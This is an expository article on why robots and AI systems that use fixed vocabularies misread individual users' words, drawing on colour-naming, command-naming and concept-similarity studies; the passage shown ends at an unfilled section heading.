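# Learning what a particular user means by a word: robots, AI assistants and the limits of fixed vocabularies

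## What it means for two people to use a word differently

A user asks a robot for the yellow block, and the robot brings a block that the user would call mustard. The robot's microphone, camera and arm all worked correctly, but its program applies "yellow" to a different range of colours than the user does. *Grounding Symbols in Multi-Modal Instructions* (Hristov, Penkov and colleagues, 2017) uses the same pair of colours to illustrate how word meanings vary from person to person.

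Any machine that takes instructions in ordinary language can run into this problem, because speakers of the same language agree on most uses of a word but disagree about the rest. A few terms help explain where the robot's differing use of a word comes from.

*Grounding* means linking a word to the things in the world, or to the sensor readings, that it applies to. Lindes and Skiker (2025), in *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World*, point out that without grounding, a machine can define its words only in terms of other words. Machines often ground colour words with a *classifier*, a program that takes measurements of a thing and returns a label for it. Given the hue of a block as a number, the classifier returns "orange" or "yellow". The *boundary* between the two words is the hue at which the label changes. People have boundaries too, but theirs are blurrier and can't be looked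 up directly.

A classifier usually learns its boundary from pictures that other people have labelled. A system trained this way before it meets its user is *pre-trained*. Pooled labels record something close to *average usage*, the way most speakers apply a word, which need not match the word's *personal meaning* for a particular user. A system has a *fixed vocabulary* if the meanings of its words stay the same regardless of use or speaker. A pre-trained classifier can keep adjusting after delivery, so its vocabulary need not be fixed. A designer can also fix a vocabulary by hand, without any training data.

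Fixed vocabularies are still common in robotics research. *EarlyCommit* (2026), a study of robots that start to act before the speaker has finished, tests them on generated scenes with a vocabulary of 6 colours and 5 shapes. Because the generator assigns the colours, the right answer to each instruction is known without human labelling, even when a test instruction swaps in a synonym such as "crimson" for "red". This design is sensible for a study of timing, but it leaves no room for a speaker who thinks that crimson things aren't red. *ProVox* (2025) criticises a similar arrangement in robot assistants that run on language models, where sharing one prompt means that all users have to call objects and behaviours by the names the designers picked.

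### Naming, boundary and criterion

People can differ over words in at least three ways, and an ordinary house has examples of all of them.

Two people have a *naming difference* when they use different words for the same thing, such as "sofa" and "couch". In *Timed picture naming norms for 800 photographs of 200 objects in English*, van Hoef, Lynott and Connell (2024) asked 60 British adults for the single most appropriate name for each picture they saw. On average, the most common name made up about 66% of the answers. The remaining third doesn't all reflect disagreement about words, since it includes people who misrecognised the object or had no name for it. People can also describe the same thing differently without having different vocabularies. Lindes and Skiker reproduce the notes of three people who had watched the same video of a kitchen task, and who wrote of a "round table with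 tablecloth", "the table" and "the gray table". Presumably each of them would have accepted the other two descriptions.

People who use the same word but draw its boundary in different places have a *boundary difference*. They agree that an ordinary teacup is a cup, for example, but disagree about how wide a cup can get before it becomes a bowl. The linguist William Labov ran the classic study of such vessels. *Avoiding Conflict* (Kabbach and Herbelot, 2021) cites it for the finding that the use of "mug", "cup", "bowl" and "vase" can vary widely between individuals as the width, depth or contents change, or as a handle is added or removed. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the disagreement was greatest over unusual vessels.

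In a *criterion difference*, two people use the same word but judge by different features, such as shape or function. In *Mind the generation gap*, White, Storms and colleagues (2018) showed 400 Dutch-speaking and 300 French-speaking Belgian adults pictures of storage containers and asked which names applied. Older adults relied more on traditional materials such as glass or cardboard, while younger adults gave more weight to plastics. A grandmother and her grandson might therefore agree on a plastic container's measurements but disagree about whether it is a bottle.

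A small piece of mathematics makes the line between boundary and criterion exact. Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms (2019), in *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization*, write the probability that person $c$ accepts item $i$ as a member of a category as

$$\Pr(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{\beta_i - \theta_c}}{1 + e^{\beta_i - \theta_c}}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is how well the item meets the criterion for the category, and $\theta_c$ is the person's threshold, or how well they require an item to meet that criterion. An item exactly at the threshold gets a "yes" half the time, and an item one unit above it gets a "yes" about 73% of the time. If two people differ only in $\theta$, they rank the items in the same order but set different cutoffs, which is a boundary difference. If they differ in the $\beta$ values, the order of the items changes, which indicates a criterion difference.

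Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, looked for this reshuffling. They gave 250 first-year psychology students eight categories with 24 candidate items each and asked for a yes or no on whether each item belonged. They then used a statistical model to find hidden groups of students who ordered the items differently, with a penalty for each extra group so that a few unusual students wouldn't count as one. One group was enough for fruits, vegetables and furniture, so different thresholds could explain those disagreements. Fish, insects, sports and tools needed two groups, and sciences needed three. For sports, the students split almost evenly between a group that treated darts as more likely to be a sport than hiking and a group that did the reverse. The two groups' orderings of all 24 activities still correlated at 0.91, so a criterion difference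 can be real and affect only a few items.

Each of these differences needs a different fix in a robot. A list of synonyms is enough to handle "sofa" and "couch". For a user with a broader notion of "cup", the system has to change a cutoff on a scale it already measures. But if the user's notion of "cup" depends on whether the object is cardboard, changing cutoffs won't help a classifier that measures only width and depth, because it has no way to represent material.

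None of the people in these examples is making a mistake. Verheyen and colleagues stress that speakers can use vague words differently without error, so it makes little sense to ask whether the mustard block is *really* yellow. Because the robot was working for this user, it needed to know what this user calls yellow.

### Which of two cups

A different problem arises when two cups stand on the table and the user says "bring me the cup". The user and the robot agree that both objects are cups, but the robot cannot tell which one the user means. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, call this ambiguity and give the example of an instruction to pick up "the apple" from a table that holds several. They reserve "vagueness" for concepts with imprecise boundaries, as in "clean this table thoroughly".

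Context can often settle an ambiguity. Lindes and Skiker list the cues people use to pick out an object, which include its category, its physical properties, pointing, its position, its place relative to other things, what people use it for, and whether someone has already mentioned it. *EarlyCommit* describes a scene in which four objects are still possible after "pick up the", three after "black", two after "block", and one after "on the right".

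That count relies on everyone agreeing which objects are black. If the user and the program disagree, more words from the user will not reveal it, because the program interprets each word by its own boundaries. Context can also hide a disagreement. If a lemon-yellow block lies next to the mustard one, a robot that always picks the yellowest candidate will choose the lemon-yellow block, which fits both meanings. A robot that asks whenever two candidates fit might ask "which yellow block?" and puzzle a user who considers only one of them yellow.

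Methods for making robots ask for help mostly target the two-cups problem. KnowNo is a framework that generates several candidate actions and uses a statistical procedure to handle doubt about which is right. Sun and colleagues conclude that it covers ambiguity and uncertainty but overlooks vagueness. For example, if the mustard block is the only thing on the table that the classifier labels "yellow", there is one candidate and apparently nothing to ask about.

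Terms for these differences vary between papers, which can mislead readers. Verheyen and Storms use "ambiguity" for the criterion differences described above and "vagueness" for boundary differences, while the 2019 paper uses "vagueness in criteria" and "vagueness in degree". A disagreement over hiking and darts has little in common with a choice between two cups, whatever it is called.

### An eight-degree gap on the colour wheel

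Colour is the simplest example because a single number, hue, can represent most of what matters. On the usual colour wheel, hue runs from 0° to 360°, with orange near 30° and yellow near 60°. Suppose a pre-trained classifier changes its label from "orange" to "yellow" at 42°, while the user's boundary is at 50°. Both boundaries are made up for illustration.

| Hue of the object | Classifier's label | User's word |
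|---|---|---|
| 30° to 42° | orange | orange |
| 42° to 50° | yellow | orange |
| 50° to 60° | yellow | yellow |

If objects are spread evenly from 30° to 60°, the classifier mislabels those in 8 of the 30 degrees for this user, or about 27%. On the other 22 degrees the two agree completely. A typical screen value for mustard has a hue of about 47°, inside the disputed band. (Mustard is also less saturated than pure yellow, which hue alone doesn't capture, and a user who has the word "mustard" to hand will prefer it to "orange" for some of these objects. That puts a naming difference on top of the boundary difference.)

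The same gap causes different errors depending on which word the user says. When the user asks for something yellow, the robot will consider anything from 42° to 60°, but the user wouldn't call 8 of those 18 degrees, or 44%, yellow. When the user asks for something orange, the robot never brings a wrong object, because everything it labels "orange" is orange to the user too. However, it overlooks 8 of the 20 degrees that the user would have accepted, so a user who mostly asks for orange things could reasonably conclude that the robot's vision is poor.

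The error rate also depends a lot on which objects are around. If their colours are spread evenly over the whole colour wheel, the disputed band covers only 8 degrees in 360, so the error rate is about 2%, assuming that the two agree everywhere else. If the objects are toy blocks in clean orange and clean yellow, there are no errors, even though neither boundary has moved. A demonstration with brightly coloured blocks therefore gives very little evidence about whether a robot shares its user's meanings.

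More training of the same kind won't help either. If average usage puts the boundary at 42°, the classifier can agree with every one of its training labels and still be right for this user only 73% of the time on the objects between orange and yellow. Another million labels from other people would only make the estimate of 42° more precise. Real boundaries are softer than this. In the formula above, a person's answers shift gradually from mostly "no" to mostly "yes", so a user with a threshold at 50° will sometimes call a block at 49° yellow. This blurs the edges of the band where the user and the classifier disagree, but the user's threshold still differs from the average.

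### Why nobody notices

Everyone can see the error when a robot drops a block, but when it delivers the mustard block, its own records show a success because it heard a request, found a match and completed the task. A confidence score from the classifier offers only partial protection. The score may well be lower at 43° than at 58°, but it measures how closely the block fits average usage. A block at 49° is well within the classifier's range for yellow but just outside the user's.

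The user is no better placed to notice the difference in meaning. The request seemed clear to them because "yellow" has an obvious meaning to them, and people tend to assume that others share their meanings, as Marti and colleagues found. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) repeats this finding in its review of earlier work. Bad lighting or a cheap camera will seem a likelier cause of the error. The natural correction, "no, the other one", gets the user the right block this time but leaves the robot's boundary at 42°. If the robot is sorting blocks into boxes in another room, the user may not correct it at all.

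People get little practice at spotting such gaps when they talk to each other. Kabbach and Herbelot argue that two speakers don't need matching concepts to communicate, and that communication succeeds more by avoiding conflict than by reaching full agreement. Their evidence comes from computer models of word meaning built from different collections of text, so it shows what is possible rather than what people actually do. Still, their argument fits the colour example fairly well. Two people with boundaries at 42° and 50° could talk about lemons and traffic cones for years without discovering the difference.

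How much this matters in practice depends on how far people differ, what a system with a fixed vocabulary does when they do, and how many of the resulting errors a user can correct with a few examples.

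## Fixed lists of command words and the names people actually use

In the early 1980s, people usually operated a computer by typing commands, and a command worked only if it was the word the programmer had picked. Four psychologists at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, wanted to know how often an untrained person would pick the same word. For *Statistical Semantics* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1983), they asked people to describe things a computer might store or do, and calculated how often two people would choose the same word for the same thing.

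| What people described | Who described it | Which word counted | Chance that two people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 kinds of correction to a typed text | 48 secretarial and high school students | The main verb in an instruction to another typist | 11% |
| 50 common things, such as a robin or a calculator | 337 university students | The first meaningful word of a description that would let someone guess the thing | 12% |
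| 64 items from a swap-and-sale notice board | 30 homemakers | The category that completed "All … are …" | 14% |
| 188 main-course recipes | 24 cooks, from novices to cookery teachers | The first index word for the recipe | 18% |

A fifth set of results, from grouping the 25 corrections into five basic operations (insert, delete, replace, move and transpose), showed 7% agreement. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) reported in *The vocabulary problem in human system communication* that the probability of two people favouring the same term was below 0.20 in all five domains they covered.

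The measure of agreement is simple. If a share $p_i$ of people use word $i$ for a thing, the chance that two people picked at random use the same word is

$$r = \sum_i p_i^2$$

because the first person says word $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the second person matches it with probability $p_i$. Suppose half of all people say "delete" and the other half divide evenly among five other verbs. Then $r$ is 0.25 + 5 × 0.01, or 0.30. Even a word that half the population prefers produces a match less than a third of the time.

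The British adults who named pictures in van Hoef, Lynott and Connell's study agreed much more often than the people in the Bell studies. If the most common name for a picture has a 66% share on average, two people will choose the same name at least 44% of the time. Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. The New York students who described a robin could not use the word "robin", and there is no settled name for moving a paragraph or for the category that a second-hand lamp belongs to. The Bell figures are therefore a good guide to how much people's words will vary at an unfamiliar command line, but they understate how much people agree on names for everyday objects such as spoons.

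If designers name commands the way the participants chose words, a new user's first attempt at a command's name will fail between 82% and 93% of the time. The 1987 paper gives the failure rate as 80–90% in many common situations.

Expertise didn't help. Cookery teachers who chose index words for other experts matched each other 11% of the time, while novices who chose words for novices matched 32% of the time. Using the most popular word for each thing roughly doubled the success rate, but only to between 15% and 36%, and no other single name could do better. Programmers also tend to want each word to name only one thing. When Furnas and colleagues added that rule, the success rate for the best recipe names fell from 31% to 11%.

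Designers have difficulty seeing this for themselves. For 24 of the 25 corrections, the command in ed, the text editor popular at the laboratory, differed from the verb that people used most. For instance, they preferred "omit" to "delete". Anyone naming a command thinks of only one or two possibilities, and Furnas and colleagues conclude that people greatly overrate how obvious their own choices are.

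### Accepting every word that users try

The 1987 paper's remedy is *unlimited aliasing*. An alias is an extra name for something that already has one. The system keeps every word users have tried and counts how often each word turned out to mean each thing. When someone types a word, the system looks up the counts and offers the most likely meanings in a short menu. The table below uses counts for three of the verbs from the text-editing study.

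| Word | Insert | Delete | Replace | Move | Transpose | First guess right | One of three guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| change | 30 | 22 | 60 | 30 | 41 | 33% | 72% |
| remove | 0 | 21 | 12 | 17 | 5 | 38% | 91% |
| reverse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 100% | 100% |

If a conventional editor defined "change" as replace, it would do the wrong thing for two out of every three uses of the word. A menu of replace, transpose and either insert or move would include the right operation 72% of the time. "Reverse" is much rarer, but everyone who used it meant the same thing. Across all the domains, rarer words tended to be slightly more precise, so a system that ignores them discards some of its best evidence.

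The percentages in the table overstate the method's success, because Furnas and colleagues used the same counts to choose the guesses and to score them. They therefore also built their tables from half of the data and tested them on the other half. For the common objects, three guesses succeeded 58% of the time on this stricter test and 88% on the lenient one, compared with 12% for a designer's single word. For recipes, the figures were 26% and 46%, compared with 18%. The opening of the 1987 paper, which Durusau (2010) quotes in *Topic Maps and the "Vocabulary Problem"*, claims improvements by factors of three to five for rich weighted lists. A modest list of synonyms achieves less, and even 15 names per common object missed 20–40% of the words that people used.

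Researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, tried something similar on real users. Good, Whiteside and colleagues (1984) gave 67 novices an email program with no menus, help or instructions, and asked them to type whatever commands seemed natural. When the program failed to recognise a command, a hidden operator could translate it so the novice could carry on. The researchers then revised the program to accept what people had typed. The first version could recognise 7% of all the commands the 67 novices typed, and the final version 76%.

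Their breakdown suggests that a small system doesn't need an unlimited list of synonyms. A third of the commands depended on the three most common synonyms for each item, but only 5% depended on the fourth and fifth, and 1% on all the others. Much of the remaining improvement came from grammar, such as letting people identify a memo by its title or sender. Larger collections seem to need more names. Gomez, Lochbaum and Landauer (1990) varied the number of names per object in a keyword search system, and people found what they were looking for markedly more often when each object had many more names.

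Furnas described an index that collects these counts from real users as they work. But pooled counts reflect average usage, so if one typist always says "change" to mean transpose, the menu will still put replace first. The 1983 paper mentions that an adaptive system could exploit differences between individuals if the same people kept using it. That would help, but people are often inconsistent in their own word choices. Each participant in the editing study saw every kind of correction twice, and the probability of using the same verb both times was only 0.34.

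### Forty people name objects for a robot

Personal robots raise the vocabulary problem again, but now the user can choose the names. In *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023) had 40 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada teach 25 household objects to a Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Each student came for five sessions and taught the robot five new objects in each. The student placed an object in front of the robot, entered a name for it on a tablet and saved pictures of it. Later the student asked for the object by name, and the robot tried to find it on the table and point to it. The students also got a sheet of paper to write down the names they had chosen, so they could remember them in later sessions.

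No object received the same label from everyone. The apple came closest, with 3 labels, and 90% of the students used the most common one. The red cup had 14 labels, and the most common, "Red Cup", accounted for only 25%. By the formula above, two students would agree on the apple about 82% of the time and on the red cup at most 25% of the time.

Some of the variety in names for the red cup may be due to the order of the sessions. In the first session, the students had taught the robot a name for a green cup, and 59% of them called it simply "Cup". When a red cup appeared in the second session, they had to decide whether to reuse that name or choose one that distinguished the two cups. Other labels differed mainly in detail, from "Honey" to "Almost Empty Yellow Honey Jar". One student jokingly named the stapler "The Better Robot". A list of aliases can handle all of these names, as long as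 the student uses the same name again.

Aliases don't help when a user calls several objects by the same name. Ayub and colleagues found that ten of the 40 students gave the same label to at least two different objects, and several of them used "Cup" for the green cup, the red cup and the mug. If all three are on the table and a student asks for a "cup", having more names for the mug doesn't help identify which one the student wants.

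The weighted menu does a little better because it can show all three and let the student choose, but that only settles the current request. If someone puts a glass tumbler on the table, the robot can't tell from the counts whether to include it under "cup", because they record which objects had the name but not what those objects have in common. To handle a new object, the robot needs a boundary on features it can measure, such as width or whether there is a handle. Pooling everyone's counts would make the menu worse for a student whose "cup" includes mugs, because 72% of the participants called the mug "Mug" and the menu would therefore rank it lower under "cup".

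The text-editing data showed a similar problem forty years earlier. When two people used the same verb, they meant the same correction, out of 25, only 15% of the time. A system could therefore recognise every word its users typed and still make the wrong change.

The Fetch study is limited as evidence about homes because all the participants were students and the sessions took place in a robotics laboratory. The robot's accuracy varied considerably from student to student. Ayub and colleagues suspect that labelling habits contributed to this, but they did not test their effect separately from other differences in teaching.

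### The case for fixed terms

A designer can let users pick up the machine's words instead of adapting the machine to theirs. People do this readily, and they do the same with each other. In *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, the psychologist Susan Brennan (1996) reports that people in one conversation had only a 10% chance of choosing the same term for a common object as people in another. Within a conversation, though, the two partners soon settled on shared terms, a process called lexical entrainment. In one set of experiments, pairs matched picture cards that included several fish, so they needed phrases such as "the rainbow fish". When only one fish remained and "fish" would have been enough, they kept terms like these 46–52% of the time. Speakers were more likely to go back to the plain word if they had a new partner.

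Brennan and colleagues then ran two experiments in which students questioned what they thought was a computer database, typing in one and speaking in the other, while a person controlled the replies. If a student asked which "college" somebody attended, the system either used "school" in its answer without comment or first asked whether the student meant "school". After the explicit question, students adopted the system's term 94% of the time when typing and 88% when speaking. After the unremarked substitution, they adopted it 37% of the time when typing and 58% when speaking, even though their own word had worked. Brennan concludes that a system should use only words that it can also accept. Its users will then move towards its vocabulary without formal training.

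The fixed words also don't have to be the ones people would have chosen. Landauer, Galotti and Hartwell (1983), in *Natural command names and initial learning*, had typists with no computer experience spend two hours learning small text editors. It made little difference whether the commands were verbs that people commonly used for the task. Giving different names to operations that needed different syntax helped a great deal. Furnas and colleagues, citing the same work, add that even unrelated random names did little or no harm to initial learning. For a short list that people use every day, a little practice may therefore solve the vocabulary problem with less effort than a table of aliases.

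Standard phraseology takes this further by training both parties in the same phrases. In air traffic control, the best-known example, a controller says "take-off" only when giving or cancelling permission to take off, and uses "departure" the rest of the time. The pilot reads the clearance back, and the controller compares it with the original. This check works because the wording is predictable. If pilots could paraphrase, the controller would have to decide each time whether a different word came from a misunderstanding or just a different habit.

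A shared standard also works between strangers. A pilot landing at an unfamiliar airport can understand a controller they have never spoken to, which would be impossible if each pair had to build its own vocabulary. Similarly, if a robot on a hospital ward had adapted to the day nurse's words, the night nurse might have trouble directing it, and anyone investigating an accident would need to know whose meanings it was using at the time. Fixed terms also have a technical advantage. Brennan notes that designers often limit the vocabulary of speech interfaces because recognition gets harder and slower as the number of possible words grows.

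These benefits depend on training, or at least on a successful first exchange, and many users have had neither. One user of an early version of the Digital mail program tried to delete a memo with "destroy", "erase", "throw away" and "clear". Each time, the program displayed a message that it had stopped understanding at that word, but it never displayed a term the user could have used instead. Asking "by 'destroy', do you mean 'delete'?" would have solved the problem, but the program could have done so only if its vocabulary already linked the two words. Teaching people a fixed vocabulary in this way therefore requires the program to have some aliases already. According to the 1983 paper, it is unreasonable to expect occasional users of a large system, such as a library catalogue, to learn a specialised vocabulary. A guest who wants something from a household robot is in much the same position.

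Entrainment also doesn't help when the user and the robot draw a word's boundary in different places. "College" and "school" caused no trouble in Brennan's experiments because both led to the same database entry. With the mustard block, the user and the robot both say "yellow" from the start, so the user has no new term to adopt. Even a read-back would miss the error, because the robot would repeat the user's own words, "yellow block."

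Aviation largely avoids this difficulty by using phrases that refer to things both sides can check, such as a heading in degrees or the number painted on a runway. A household could decide that yellow begins at a hue of 42°, but everyone in it would have to learn to see that line. Brennan suggests that a system should instead check with each user that they both attach a term to compatible concepts, and keep a record for their next conversation. She presents this as an experiment worth trying and warns that methods borrowed from human conversation may not work with computers.

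## How much speakers of one language differ over colours and common nouns

The Bell and Waterloo studies recorded which names people chose for things. To find out where a person stops applying a name, an experimenter also has to watch what people do when they hear it. *The color communication game* (Brown and Lindsey, 2023) tested both how people choose colour words and how they respond to them.

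### A guessing game with 30 colours

Each player had an iPad that the others couldn't see. Players began as senders, typing a single word for each of 30 colour samples shown one at a time. The samples were black, white, grey, 17 good examples of known colour categories and 10 other colours. Players then became receivers, read the words another player had typed, and guessed which sample each word described. In the first round, senders didn't know that anyone would have to guess from their words.

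Seventy pairs of English speakers and 63 pairs of Somali speakers played. The English pairs came from only 31 people at a college of optometry, because they played in groups of two to four and each person guessed from the words of everyone else in the group. The Somali speakers had recently arrived in the United States and played through interpreters. On average, an English speaker used about 21 different words for the 30 samples, and a Somali speaker used 10 or 11.

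Brown and Lindsey first calculated how much a receiver could learn from the words if she understood only those she had used herself. Their measure was *mutual information*, the amount by which a message reduces uncertainty, counted in bits. One bit cuts the number of equally likely candidates in half. The formula is

$$I = \sum_{s,r} p(s,r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s,r)}{p(s)\,p(r)}$$

where $s$ is the sample the sender saw and $r$ is the sample the receiver picks. The calculation makes two assumptions about the receiver. If she used the sender's word herself, she picks at random among the samples she gave it to. If she didn't, she picks at random among all the samples.

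Four blocks that run from green to blue are enough to show how this works.

| Sender's words for the four blocks | Receiver's words for them | Mutual information | Blocks the receiver gets right, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, green, blue, blue | green, green, blue, blue | 1 bit | 2 of 4 |
| green, green, azure, azure | green, green, blue, blue | 0.31 bits | 1.5 of 4 |
| green, green, blue, blue | green, blue, blue, blue | 1 bit | 1.67 of 4 |

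In the first row, either word narrows four blocks down to two, which conveys one bit, the most any pair can achieve with two words. The maximum for a receiver with $w$ words is $\log_2 w$ bits, and two players reach it if they use the same words for the same samples and spread the words evenly over the samples. In the second row, the receiver does not use "azure", and most of the information is lost.

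The real pairs fell about 1.7 bits below their maximum in both languages. For a receiver with 21 words, the maximum is about 4.4 bits, enough to narrow 30 samples down to one or two. With 1.7 bits less, the receiver is left with four or five. A typical Somali receiver would be left with about nine samples instead of three.

The third row of the table shows a weakness in this measure. The two players draw the line between green and blue in different places, and the receiver will never pick the second block when the sender means it. The mutual information is still one bit, because her choice always depends on which word she heard. A boundary difference alone therefore doesn't lower the mutual information. The 1.7-bit shortfall mainly reflects words that the receiver hadn't used and words that cover unequal numbers of samples. It is strong evidence of naming differences, but little evidence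 about the kind of gap that caused the trouble with the mustard block.

### Words people understand but don't use

Brown and Lindsey also simulated the game from the naming data, using the same two assumptions. Real receivers in both languages chose exactly the right sample more often than the simulated ones, and Somali receivers did so 1.9 times as often. The published averages imply that Somali receivers found roughly six of the 30 samples, compared with three in the simulation and one expected from blind guessing.

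The main reason is that people know more colour words than they offer when they can give only one per sample. English senders used 19 terms for a group of teal and light blue samples, and receivers still chose from the right part of the palette. In the simulation, a receiver who had typed "teal" and then read an unfamiliar synonym would have guessed among all 30 samples, including black and white.

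A robot's records of what a user says will show only some of the words that user understands, so the robot can safely use some words the user has never said to it. But a robot that understands only the words on its own list is in the same position as the simulated receiver. A good table of aliases would let it understand many of the other words users say.

Asking people to be more precise had limited benefits. When the English speakers played a second round knowing that others would guess from their words, they increased their vocabularies to about 26 words each. Players then recovered their own samples more easily, with a gain of 0.40 bits in mutual information. Between players, the gain was only 0.13 bits, too small to distinguish from zero, although the number of exactly correct choices rose by about 16%. A user who switches from "green" to a more exact word may therefore be making a distinction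 that only they would recognise.

Receivers also tended to choose typical examples, favouring the most typical blue over the dark blue when they read "blue". Brown and Lindsey suggest that receivers considered what else the sender could have typed, since someone looking at the dark blue sample could have chosen "navy". Similarly, a person who hears "the yellow block" may rule out a mustard-coloured one because the speaker could have said "mustard". A simple classifier treats every hue on the yellow side of its boundary as a possible match.

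Players weren't fully consistent in their own use of words either. When English speakers got their own words back, about 91% of the time they chose a sample they had given that word. Brown and Lindsey attribute the misses to memory and to small shifts in the range of each word, even within one session.

### Speakers with and without teal

One reason two people use "green" for different colours is that one of them has an extra word for a neighbouring colour. Lindsey and Brown (2014), in *The color lexicon of American English*, asked 51 Americans to name 330 colour samples with any single words they liked. They used 122 different words, which a statistical analysis grouped into 20 categories. Eleven of these were the *basic colour terms*, a standard set that includes red, green and blue. The other nine included peach, teal, lavender and maroon.

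The participants followed two main patterns. Some divided the range between green and blue into just those two colours, and others had a separate teal category in the middle. Women used more colour words than men, and more of them followed the pattern with teal.

In another part of the study, participants could use only basic terms, so they gave basic names to the samples they had earlier called teal or peach. Most of the samples with non-basic names lay at the boundaries between basic categories, where people agreed least. Teal, for example, covers colours for which other speakers have to decide between green and blue.

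This creates a problem for a system that learns words one at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that one user doesn't use the word "teal" and switches from "green" to "blue" at a hue of 180°, while another calls everything from 165° to 195° teal. If asked for "something blue", a robot could bring the first user an object at 185°, but the second user would call that object teal. Teaching the robot "teal" as an additional label would not be enough, because it would also have to narrow the range of hues it calls "green" and "blue" for the second user.

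Such splits also occur in other languages. Lindsey and Brown (2009), in *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity*, analysed the colour words of 2,367 people, mostly speakers of unwritten languages. They sorted these speakers into three to six naming systems that recur around the world, and found that speakers of one language didn't all use the same system.

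### Eyesight and steadiness

People may name colours differently because colours look different to them. If so, an engineer could measure a user's colour vision and adjust the robot's camera to match. Simoncelli, Charkhtab Basim and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in focal colors and color naming*, tested this explanation with 18 English speakers who had normal colour vision. In one task, participants adjusted a coloured field until it looked pure red, green, blue or yellow, or an even mixture such as orange. In the other, they labelled a wide range of colours with eight colour terms and grey.

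Participants differed on both tasks, but which colours looked pure to a person was only weakly related to where they drew the boundaries between words. Adjusting the colours mathematically so that each would look more similar to different people didn't improve agreement on names. A camera correction changes the colours that reach the classifier but not the boundaries between words, so it would probably leave most naming disagreements in place too.

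Yellow was the exception because its appearance and boundaries were more closely related, so differences in eyesight could explain some of the disagreement over the mustard block. The study, reported in a conference abstract, had 18 participants, which is too few to estimate how much.

The boundary a single person draws between two colours also varies from one attempt to the next. Parraga and Akbarinia (2016), in *NICE*, asked 17 native English speakers to adjust the colour of a patch until it was midway between two named colours, such as orange and yellow. On average, one person's repeated settings were spread about 1.3 times as widely as the settings of different people. For the boundary between orange and yellow, the spread was 8 to 11 units within one person and 6 to 9 between people, where one unit is about the smallest difference a person can see.

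Simoncelli and colleagues, by contrast, found significantly more variation between people than within them. Differences in method may explain much of the conflict. Parraga and Akbarinia varied the saturation and the route between the two colours from trial to trial, and they used a quick method that sacrificed some precision to collect more data. Part of what looks like one person's inconsistency therefore probably comes from differences between trials. Still, Parraga and Akbarinia's result is a good reason to doubt any single correction. If the user calls one block at 47° orange, the robot shouldn't fix its boundary at 47° on that evidence alone.

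### Is a penguin more like a chicken or a whale?

Nouns are harder to study than colours because no single scale runs from "finch" to "robin". Marti and colleagues therefore compared people's meanings indirectly, through similarity judgements. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave half of them ten animals and the other half ten politicians. Each person was assigned one target, such as a finch, and said which of two others was more similar to it. They did this twice for each of the 36 possible pairs of the remaining nine. They also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

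People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, so most of them weren't guessing. Marti and colleagues estimate that two people picked at random agree 50% of the time.

The 50% figure is hard to interpret. On a question with two possible answers, two random people will agree at least half the time however opinion is divided, because $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ is never less than 0.5. But the scores for individual targets ranged from 33% to 62%, so they can't be simple counts of matching answers, and comparing 50% directly with 88% probably exaggerates the difference. Individual questions are easier to interpret. *How Much Do We Agree on What Words Mean?*, by Lupyan, Piantadosi and colleagues, reports that 44% of people thought a seal was more similar to a whale than to a penguin. Two random people would agree on that question about 51% of the time, just above the 50% minimum.

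Marti and colleagues' main evidence comes from sorting people into groups by their answers. Their statistical method favours few groups but adds one when the existing groups fit the answers badly. If nine people are already in groups of six and three, a tenth person starts with a 6 in 10 chance of belonging to the larger group, a 3 in 10 chance of belonging to the smaller one, and a 1 in 10 chance of needing a new group. The method then adjusts those chances by how well the person's answers match each group's, allowing for the 12% of repeated questions on which people contradicted themselves. It reassigns everyone many times until the grouping is stable.

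If everyone had the same concept of a finch and just answered a little carelessly, this method should usually find one group. With up to 100 people per target, it found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. Marti and colleagues then estimated how many groups they had missed, using a formula that ecologists use to estimate unseen species. The formula relies on how many groups contain only one or two people. For example, if 100 people form ten groups, four with one member and two with two, the basic version adds about four unseen groups. For some targets, the estimated number of groups in the whole population reached 50.

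The sizes of the groups matter more than their number, because most people could belong to one group even when there are many. The chance that two random people belong to the same group is found by squaring each group's share of people and adding the results, the same calculation that gave the agreement figures for command names. This chance ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. A 70% chance means that at least seven people in ten share one concept, while an even split into seven groups would give about 14%.

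Participants were poor at judging how many people shared their answers. On most questions, they guessed that about two-thirds of people would agree with them, whether the true share was 80% or close to zero. Their guesses rose reliably only when almost everyone did agree. The 44% who chose the whale for the seal thought that 75% of people would do the same. Asking users whether they use a word in an unusual way is therefore unlikely to work, because those who do will usually say no.

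### What the animal comparisons measure

The participants would probably have agreed almost completely on which birds are penguins, but they weren't asked. Someone who likens a penguin to a whale may simply be thinking about where animals live. In *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, Duan and Lupyan (2023) looked for such habits by asking people to choose between a biological relative and an animal that is similar in some other way, such as whether a cow is more like a caribou or a rooster. About two-thirds of the participants were consistent in how they weighed the two kinds of similarity, and some relied on biological family far less than others.

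In a second experiment, 80 people also compared objects, such as a train with a motorcycle and a platform. Those who favoured biological relatives among animals tended to favour objects of the same type, with a correlation of 0.33. So some of the variation that Marti and colleagues found probably comes from differences in how people judge similarity in general, rather than from how they think of finches or seals in particular.

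In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues avoided comparisons between animals by asking 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. They again found between 6 and 11 groups for each animal. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that two people who disagree about this may have the same idea of a seal but different ideas of grace.

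These experiments show convincingly that people associate different things with the same noun. They give less evidence about where people draw the noun's boundary, which matters more for a robot that has to decide whether an object counts as a cup.

### Cups, bowls and oysters

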